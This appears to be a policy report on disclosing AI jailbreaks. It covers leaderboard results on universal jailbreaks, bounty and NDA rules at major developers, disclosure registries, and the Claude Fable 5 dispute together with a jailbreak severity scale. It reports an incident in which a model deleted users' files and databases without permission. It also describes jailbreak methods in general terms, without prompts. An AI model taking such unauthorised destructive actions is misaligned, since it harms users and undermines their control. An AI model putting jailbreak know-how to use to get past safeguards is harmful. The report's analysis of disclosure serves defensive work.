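FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measured the second possibility in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, had experts assemble 500 more, and tested both sets on four leading models. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields,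 such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |

About one random attack in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok, and about one in 56 for Gemini. Experts did far better, but mostly against the same weak points that the random search had exposed. Keeping one more jailbreak for either model secret therefore does little to stop an attacker with similar tools. A working universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would be scarce, so publishing one would give attackers something they could not easily get otherwise. The same technique can therefore deserve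 an embargo at one company and hardly need one at another, and if it works at both, the better-defended company has more to lose from early publication.

These prices assume a toolkit that specialists had already built, as FAR.AI notes in its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The summary also estimates that anyone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching. A novice with those pieces is still less well equipped than the testers, so publishing a finished jailbreak could help many people even where experts would gain nothing. The zeros rule out a success rate much above 0.3% for random attacks of this kind, but the test excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.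 They also cite the finding of tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, but this is the same FAR.AI result, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, is an author of both works.

Applying the rule also requires care about what exactly is common knowledge. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a researcher who jailbroke products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI describes publishing the general categories of approach that had worked, because earlier papers had already documented them, and withholding the exact prompts, which could have helped attackers without adding much for science. This is a sensible use of the rule. The researcher also told none of the three companies before publishing, on the grounds that the weakness was not new. The rule doesn't justify that, because it covers only how widely people may discuss a weakness. A company may know of a category of attack without knowing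 that its current product is vulnerable to it.

### How long repair takes

In the first row of the timing table, each day without a fix adds a loss of 5,952 units. The loss from publishing immediately would be close to the gain of 5,420 units if the repair took one day, but far greater if it took months.

Google thinks disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper, who works at the research training programme MATS, and Gleave quote this reason but disagree, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples.

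*Rapid Response* (2024) suggests that defenders can benefit from observed jailbreaks, at least in the laboratory. The method generates many variations on a few observed jailbreaks and uses them to train a separate model that filters requests. In the benchmark, this sharply reduced the success of both the observed jailbreaks and kinds the filter had not seen, but the filter also refused modestly more harmless requests. However, a benchmark does not include attackers who adapt to the new filter. Xander Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks and defences evolve together, with attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improve. His team has found and reported a number of attacks and then worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix them.

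FAR.AI's account gives Google's view some support. It maintains that every weakness it found belongs to a known class with a known defence, but it also credits the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. Both views can be right, because a company that already runs good filters can quickly add a new jailbreak to the training data, while a company without them has to build them first. Progress can also be uneven. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four fields.

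The safety argument proposed in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes that a developer patches vulnerabilities every 24 hours. This is a design assumption in a worked example, and it leaves out the time a company takes to notice a report. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes such a delay. The researchers wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, without meaningful feedback. They then contacted individual safety researchers at the company, one of whom answered and promised to pass a detailed report to the relevant teams. OpenAI replied within days of receiving its report. The researchers consider findings like theirs "inherently complex to fix".

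### How long published jailbreaks keep working

The few direct measurements suggest that the exact wording of a jailbreak stops working much sooner than the idea behind it. Fire and colleagues began with a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and found that many leading models were still vulnerable. They then developed it into a broader attack that worked on nearly all the models they tested. Seven months is a minimum, since they checked only once, while the method still worked. If the jailbreak in the first row of the table lasted that long, the loss from immediate publication would be about 1.25 million units.

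Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to do poorly because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they rewrote each one around the same mechanism. The mechanism still worked on two models. A report that omits the prompt but clearly explains the mechanism may therefore give attackers the part that works longer.

Attention to any single jailbreak prompt may fade over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracks votes on a jailbreak-sharing website during 2023, when different prompts dominated at different times. Its daily samples come from a simulation that assumes people choose prompts according to those votes, so they are better evidence of which prompts were visible than of how often anyone used them.

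Fixes for ordinary software can also take longer than Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison suggests. *Aftershock* (2026) tracks how long fixes to Linux, the open-source system that Android is built on, take to reach Android. The median delay was 21.5 days for Android's monthly versions of the Linux core, and 8.5% of cases still lacked the fix after 90 days. For releases to Google's Pixel phones the median was 181 days, though from only eight cases. The fixes were public from the first day, so attackers could read them and work out the bugs while most phones were still exposed. A company that hosts its own chatbot has an advantage here, because users don't have to install its fixes.

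### Two disclosures in 2023

Two groups of researchers had to make these judgements in 2023, before the industry had much practice with them.

In July, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described a jailbreak method developed on open-weight models. The jailbreaks it produced also worked on closed products from other companies, including ChatGPT. The researchers told the companies that hosted the closed models before publishing. They then released the method in full because, they said, it was simple to implement, similar techniques had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team would have found it eventually. They added that it would do little extra harm for the time being because manual jailbreaks were already so widespread.

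Shevlane and Dafoe would accept the argument that publishing a method probably does less harm if attackers could find it unaided. But they think researchers should set aside the argument that a paper adds little to what others have published, because everyone in a field can make that argument at once. They would have each researcher ask what the whole field should do.

In *Wired* that August, Will Knight reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had blocked the paper's examples but had no general defence. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent Knight new examples that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said the group had thousands. Waiting longer to publish would have protected users only if it had led to a general defence, and the researchers doubted that anyone could provide one soon. Publication gave other researchers a standard attack to test defences against.

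Nasr, Carlini and colleagues waited longer before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, which showed that ChatGPT could reproduce passages from its training data, some of which contained personal information. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries. They informed OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, after the 90 days customary for software vulnerabilities. That convention suited this flaw better than it suits most jailbreaks, because a leak of private data is plainly a breach of confidentiality.

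The researchers argued that by then it was safe to publish and that people who build on language models needed the warning, especially for uses involving private data. A few days later, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had started to treat the kind of request the researchers had used as a possible breach of its terms. This blocked one way of getting the data out, but the researchers had warned in a blog post that such a patch would not fix the underlying vulnerability, which is that the model memorises part of its training data.

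## How companies and registries sort the reports they receive

In 2023 both groups of researchers wrote to the companies directly and chose their own publication dates. A researcher who finds a jailbreak today has to deal with reward programmes, feedback forms and contracts, each with its own rules about what is covered and who may talk about it. Suppose she finds a universal jailbreak that works on chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Meta and Microsoft, and gets detailed answers about biological weapons and cyberattacks. She wants all six companies to fix it and would like to publish afterwards.

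### OpenAI

OpenAI has at least five sets of rules that could apply to her report, and its name for the finding varies among them.

| Rules | OpenAI's term for the finding | What happens to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Security bug bounty (November 2025 version) | Model safety issue | Out of scope; OpenAI redirects it to a feedback form |
| Content form | Potential policy violation | OpenAI accepts it and keeps it confidential |
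| Policy on CVE numbers | AI model safety vulnerability | It gets no CVE number |
| Safety bug bounty | Jailbreak | Out of scope, with possible exceptions |
| Biology bounty | Universal jailbreak | It can earn $50,000, under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) |

OpenAI's security bug bounty, on Bugcrowd, pays up to $20,000 for a vulnerability. It excludes jailbreaks because model safety issues are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly, and they often need substantial research. OpenAI makes an exception if a jailbreak also has a security effect that it can verify on one of its services. Its safe harbour, a promise not to sue, extends to research on model issues that follows the policy, so it can cover jailbreaks that the bounty won't pay for.

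Users can also send their findings through OpenAI's *Report Content* form, which is for "potential policy violations or illegal content". OpenAI asks for links to the content and notifies its owner if it takes action. This process suits a harmful image that someone has shared much better than it suits a method of attack. In their survey of reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues label the scope of this form "Safety Incident" and that of the Bugcrowd form "Vulnerability". If the researcher sends the same transcript to both, it counts as an incident on one and a vulnerability on the other, and only the content form accepts it.

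OpenAI (2025) calls jailbreaks "AI model safety vulnerabilities" in its policy on CVE numbers, but excludes them because the policy covers only threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also generally reserves no CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, so a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot would probably be excluded for that reason too.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a safety bug bounty for serious risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). This program, too, excludes jailbreaks. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent if they work in at least 50% of attempts. This threshold applies to q, the success rate of a deliberate attempt, and a good universal jailbreak would easily pass it. One difference between the two is that a hijacked agent harms OpenAI's own customer.

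OpenAI's examples of excluded jailbreaks are mild ones that produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. It will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. A researcher could argue that a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions leads directly to user harm, but OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty on the grounds that they don't have a discrete fix.

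Her remaining option is the biology bounty. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary programme into a permanent private one and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. She must apply, be an existing ChatGPT user and sign an NDA. An earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), required entrants to find one prompt that made the model answer ten biology and chemistry questions without triggering its moderation. That test is precise and useful, but it covers only half of what she has found.

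### Anthropic

Anthropic closed its disclosure programme for ordinary security flaws on 7 May 2026. The programme's rules (Anthropic, 2026) excluded adversarial testing of its models, but Anthropic invited people to send jailbreaks to a separate email address. It asked researchers to agree the timing of publication with it and encouraged them to report a shared flaw separately to each company affected. Under its current bug bounty, Anthropic still supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities and asks them to coordinate the timing.

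The terms are very different for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for universal jailbreaks that get past its safety classifiers, the separate AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic also has a programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, set up after the US government intervened over that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe that programme's terms.

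| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| NDA | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
| Telling other companies | Apparently needs consent | Allowed |
| Reward | Up to $35,000 | None |

The division by subject works badly for a universal jailbreak. If a researcher reports one as a cyber jailbreak and later publishes the technique, readers also learn how to ask about biological weapons. Anthropic could delay this by not agreeing to a publication date. If she reports the same technique under the biology terms, she needs permission even to mention that it existed. By choosing which transcripts to submit, she chooses between a reward and the freedom to publish.

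Stricter terms for biology are defensible because a single success could do far more harm, and because Anthropic gives participants a set of harmful biological questions that it would be unwise to circulate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the strength of outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk. Both may have played a part, since pressure can explain why Anthropic opened one channel and severity can explain why it has not opened the other.

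The biology terms are also one-sided. Anthropic may use, share and publish what participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them.

### Google, SpaceXAI, Meta and Microsoft

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues explain that Google divides prompt-based attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability reward programme. It sends content violations to other channels.

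*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes Google as rejecting jailbreak reports because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because "fully mitigating may be completely infeasible". The first reason is sound for a prompt that makes a chatbot swear, but much weaker for one that produces weapons instructions. The second overlaps with the dispute over how quickly companies can repair a jailbreak.

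Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product reporting channels. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as offensive or unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. They can also report a legal problem and explain why the content is unlawful in their country, though Google warns that it may take no action. Neither channel lets researchers describe the method they used to get the answers, and engineers would need that description to block the method.

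SpaceXAI excludes model issues from its bug bounty and directs them to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report, but he had no way of knowing whether it had or when it would be safe to publish.

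Meta also excludes jailbreaks and problems with a model's content. Among vendors' reasons for exclusions, Piao and colleagues quote Meta's objection that some issues "cannot consistently be reproduced". This is a fair complaint about a single odd answer but a poor reason for rejecting a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines as a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers.

Microsoft's position is the least clear of the six. It publishes a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems, and it revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor Piao and colleagues studied. They do not record whether a universal jailbreak fits any type in that table. One type is an input that produces "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output", which would exclude a technique that works only some of the time.

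### What 264 vendors accept

The six companies are unusual in having detailed rules. Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors listed by the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them, and only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI flaws. They then sorted the vendors into three groups.

- Proactive (46 vendors, about 17%, though the paper gives 16%). These vendors specify which AI flaws they accept. Only nine of them go further and actively encourage such reports with detailed guidance.
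- Silent (115 vendors, 44%). They have a channel but don't mention AI in their own policies. For 49 of these, the bounty platform that hosts the policy has added AI categories to its submission form.
- Restrictive (103 vendors, 39%). This group consists of the 96 vendors without a channel and seven that explicitly refuse AI reports.

"Restrictive" therefore mostly means that the company has no policy, and some of those companies may never have considered the question. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. The coding tool Cursor's policy didn't, but the company patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. A proactive vendor may well turn the researcher's report away, since Google and Meta are both among the nine that actively encourage AI reports.

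The kind of flaw matters more. The table counts how often the policies listed some common types as in or out of scope.

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented content) | 1 | 6 |

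The counts are small, and the 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks rests on three of 11 mentions. But the pattern is plausible. Vendors accept a flaw when its description names a security goal that it breaks, such as control over who can read data. They tend to refuse a flaw known by the name of its technique or by its consequences for the public. Their most common reasons for exclusions were that nobody had shown a security impact (eight mentions) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Other reasons were that staff could not reproduce the flaw (five), that the risk was low (four) and that no patch was possible (two).

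Vendors whose policies mention AI also tend to treat researchers better in other ways. Of these policies, 67% include a safe harbour and 65% commit to a timetable for responses, compared with 18% and 31% of the policies that don't mention AI. These vendors probably have more developed security programmes in general, so mentioning AI need not be the cause.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports. Of its 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, 320 involved the vendors whose policies they analysed. Toxic content and false or misleading information together made up 47% of the incidents. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), which receive much attention in the policies of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, made up less than 10%.

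Some of this mismatch comes from how people collect the data, a bias that Piao and colleagues acknowledge. Journalists notice a chatbot that insults someone, while a company can quietly repair a flaw that exposed its model. But the companies are still partly responsible, because their programmes are least likely to accept the failures that reach the public most often. The people who find those failures therefore have little reason to go to the company first.

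### What the registries record

The researcher could also report to an organisation that doesn't sell a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, four belonging to developers and the rest to security coordinators, databases and other bodies. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC accept only vulnerabilities through their security report forms. The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository (another public collection) and the OECD's reporting framework cover hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents.

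Only three of the 12 systems let a reporter remain anonymous. Nine have some route to public disclosure, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's content form, the one that would accept the researcher's jailbreak without an application or an NDA, offers none of these.

The forms also differ in how much information they collect, from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or plans to. A coordinator needs to know this first, because an embargo doesn't protect anyone once a jailbreak is public.

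Some evidence is too dangerous to send to any company or registry. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, even possessing the image as proof may be a crime, and few of the reporting systems warn people about this. Longpre and colleagues' form, FLARE-AI, blocks such reports and directs the person to the proper authorities.

FLARE-AI sorts everything else by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. CERT/CC's notice of April 2025 recorded no harm from the two jailbreaks, but anyone could use them, so they were vulnerabilities under both this test and CERT/CC's own.

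The other entry, in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, is *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*. Several developers had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted files and entire databases without permission. The monitor classifies this as an "AI incident" because the harm had happened, it was significant and the AI system played a pivotal part in it. The entry attributes the deletions to a malfunction and to misalignment in how the model interpreted users' instructions and permissions.

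The explanation does not cover FLARE-AI's second question, which here is whether an outsider could induce the same deletions. The OECD marks the text as AI-generated and not its official view, and the quality is uneven. For example, the entry lists the system's task as "Content generation", an odd description of a model that deleted databases. The entry's classification of the event is reasonable for the harm users suffered, but a developer can't conclude from it that nobody could exploit the flaw.

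The monitor works from news articles, so the public already knew about the deletions when the entry appeared. CERT/CC learned of the jailbreaks from the people who had found them, and it could still decide when to publish. The labels therefore differ partly because the two organisations get their information in different ways. If the researcher had given her jailbreak to a newspaper, an incident monitor might have recorded it too, perhaps as a hazard if nobody had been harmed yet.

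### Agreements that outlast the fix

Companies have good reason to keep a flaw private at first. OpenAI explains in its CVE policy that secrecy can protect users and systems until there is a solution or a sufficient mitigation. It will then agree a disclosure timetable with the finder. Anthropic coordinates the disclosure date for a similar reason, to prevent harm to its services, its customers and others. For both companies, the need for secrecy should shrink once a fix is in place.

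The biology programmes restrict disclosure further. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose "even resolved" jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 programme put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms do more for the companies' reputations than for the public. They add that it is legally unclear whether a participant may warn a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. That is the most serious defect for the researcher, whose jailbreak works on six companies' chatbots, because she could lose the right to warn the other five by accepting one company's reward.

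There are good reasons to withhold a jailbreak's method even after a fix. The underlying mechanism often still works after the exact wording has been blocked, so "resolved" may mean only that one version has stopped working. Details of the classifiers could also help the next attacker. These reasons do not justify withholding the fact that someone found a universal jailbreak, how serious it was or how long the repair took, since none of this would help an attacker much.

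NDAs also deter some of the people companies want to attract. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one for the privilege of telling an organisation what is wrong with it. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, users of the programmers' forum Hacker News were largely critical, and one user in the field wrote that the NDA was "a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish on X instead. They also report that Anthropic has argued that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market. That is a strong argument for the $35,000 reward, but not for the permanent confidentiality it requires.

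### Companies grading their own flaws

The company that receives a jailbreak usually also decides how serious it is. In its biology programme, Anthropic grades answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric and pays at its "sole criteria and discretion". For ordinary software vulnerabilities, by contrast, OpenAI starts from Bugcrowd's vulnerability rating taxonomy. It can change the rating at its discretion, but promises a detailed explanation when it lowers one.

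Companies like to announce that their models have withstood outside testing, so a severe rating for a universal jailbreak embarrasses them. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper report that companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repair and do not guarantee that they will act. Both campaign for a different system, so they have an interest in this account. Outsiders cannot check how often companies rate findings too low, because the rubrics and most of the results are private.

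Finders have the opposite incentive, since a higher grade brings more money and attention. Piao and colleagues describe vendors struggling with the volume of reports with no security implications. A published scale would therefore protect companies from exaggerated claims and finders from low grades. Some companies have begun work on one for cyber jailbreaks.

### Fear of liability

A written assessment of a flaw can also become evidence in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the record could help plaintiffs prove negligence. If so, a company has a reason not to acknowledge a jailbreak report, and another reason to call the finding "feedback" instead of a vulnerability.

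The evidence that this happens is indirect. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to leading AI models, then retreated after public criticism. This shows that the company worries about liability, but not how its staff handle reports. SpaceXAI's automated reply to Barton-Cooper could equally be the result of an understaffed safety team. Ignoring a report may also be poor legal protection, because the sender keeps a copy of the email, and a plaintiff could use it to argue that the company had been warned. The company does, however, avoid creating a document in which its own staff rate the flaw as severe.

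## The Fable 5 jailbreak and the scales for rating severity

In June 2026 the US government treated a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a national security matter, while Anthropic considered it minor. The dispute took the model offline for 19 days. Anthropic, and later an industry body, then published scales for rating jailbreak severity, which would give the two sides common terms for discussing future disagreements.

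### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, who use it for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore give ordinary users roughly the capabilities Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

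Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government then learned of the researchers' report. Anthropic does not explain how, but Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a newsletter for security professionals, describes the report as reaching the government from Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic also does not say whether Amazon had told it first. Under coordinated disclosure, Amazon would have told Anthropic first and given it weeks to respond.

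On 12 June, three days after the release, the government imposed export controls on both models with immediate effect. Tom's Hardware reported that the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, first, but only to a set of US organisations that officials had approved. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

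Anthropic published its account of the dispute on 30 June. It described the researchers' method only in general terms, as a way of prompting the model to identify vulnerabilities, and included no prompts. The government said little publicly. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" but did not say how severe the jailbreak was. Amazon does not appear to have commented publicly. The only detailed public account of the finding therefore comes from Anthropic, whose safeguards had failed.

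### How serious it was

Anthropic's safety classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, to make it less likely that a harmful one gets through. Anthropic calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It then distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how far they reach:

- A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something inside the safety margin, or sometimes something ambiguous.
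- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets it to do one specific dangerous thing.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite what is evidently Amazon's finding, which they call an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", to show that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous. If Anthropic is right, the case is weak evidence for that claim. It shows how strongly a government may react to a limited jailbreak, but not much about what an attacker would have gained from it.

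Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. An attacker who can get the same result from a weaker model has little reason to jailbreak a stronger one.

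This is a good argument about the outputs in Amazon's report, but a weaker one about the technique. The researchers tried only some tasks, and a determined attacker might have taken the technique further. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capability unique to Mythos 5, but doesn't explain how it tested this or how it set the task for the weaker models. Finding a flaw in a short piece of vulnerable code is much easier than searching a large program for it.

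The exploit code is the hardest part of the report to call minor. In a follow-up post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual use means that both attackers and defenders want the capability. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is low-risk dual use, while developing exploits is high-risk dual use, which Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block. At least one output in the report therefore seems to belong to a category that Anthropic meant to block, although the company described the whole episode as involving only routine defensive work. But the code may have been just an ordinary proof of concept, which can be far from a usable attack. Outsiders can't tell how far without seeing it.

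Some outsiders have seen part of the evidence. Resilient Cyber mentions a podcast in which Katie Moussouris discussed reviewing parts of the report, apparently in support of Anthropic's reading. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined both the original safeguards and the improved ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, government testers endorsed the safeguards that were in place when the government acted against the model.

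### What the fix cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says that the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and thought them strong.

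The 99% block rate applies only to the reported version of the jailbreak. Attackers can often rewrite a blocked jailbreak, and the rate could be much lower for a good variation. Anthropic gives no figure for variations.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. Even a small increase could affect many people, because ordinary programmers vastly outnumber attackers. In a hypothetical example, if 1,000 requests a day use the technique and 10 million are ordinary coding requests, the classifier would stop about 990 of the requests that use the technique. If it also flagged one additional ordinary request in every thousand, it would block 10,000 ordinary requests, or about ten harmless requests for each harmful one.

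While covering the existing safeguards, Resilient Cyber's writer asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, and the safeguards switched him to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic handles all such blocks by switching to Opus 4.8, which makes the security benefit of the new classifier hard to see. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so someone the classifier blocks may get the same help from Opus 4.8 unless its own safeguards block the request. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the bypass was never dangerous. But it also suggests that programmers are putting up with more refusals for a small gain in security, and that the classifier's main benefit was to help end the export controls.

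### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic concludes from the dispute that without an agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, developers don't know which findings to fix first and governments don't know when to act. On 30 June the company announced that it was drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version within days, as *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July.

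The scale is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Anyone using it scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or significant help to experts, with severe consequences if misused |
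| Breadth | How many distinct targets or tasks does the same technique work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

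Capability gain concerns skill in cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that speeds up professionals scores higher than one that only helps beginners. Ease of weaponization concerns skill in handling language models. A jailbreak that took an expert in prompting to use, but gave that person something a professional hacker would value, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

Errors in the output also reduce the capability gain. If the model lists a hundred supposed vulnerabilities and only a few are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to identify those few.

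The sum of the four scores determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level if it underestimates the risk, but they may not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an exceptionally dangerous output, a flaw that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another open finding.

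Under the first rule, the Amazon jailbreak is almost certainly CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were sound, since weaker models could do everything in the report. Anthropic wrote the rule immediately after a dispute that it would have settled in Anthropic's favour, so it deserves careful scrutiny. The rule is still sensible, and Shevlane and Dafoe also started by asking what attackers would have had without a publication.

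### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in logging software used in a great many programs, which became public in December 2021. It imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell at different times. Two versions are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the vulnerability, so the rating is severe. In the third version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in each version, but the rating changes because attackers now have better tools.

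The following scores are invented to show how the calculation works and assume every axis runs from 0 to 4. The technique finds only this one vulnerability, so its breadth is 0.

| | December 2021, finder keeps the jailbreak confidential | December 2021, jailbreak is public | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | 0 | not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 | not scored |
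| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | not scored |
| Total | 7 of 16 | 11 of 16 | CJS-0 |

Seven out of 16 is a low total for a method of finding one of the most serious vulnerabilities of its decade. The technique's narrowness lowers the total, but a single vulnerability in software that so many programs use can do enormous damage. Anthropic allows a higher rating when an output is severe enough, and its first example is a novel, hard-to-discover critical vulnerability in widely deployed software.

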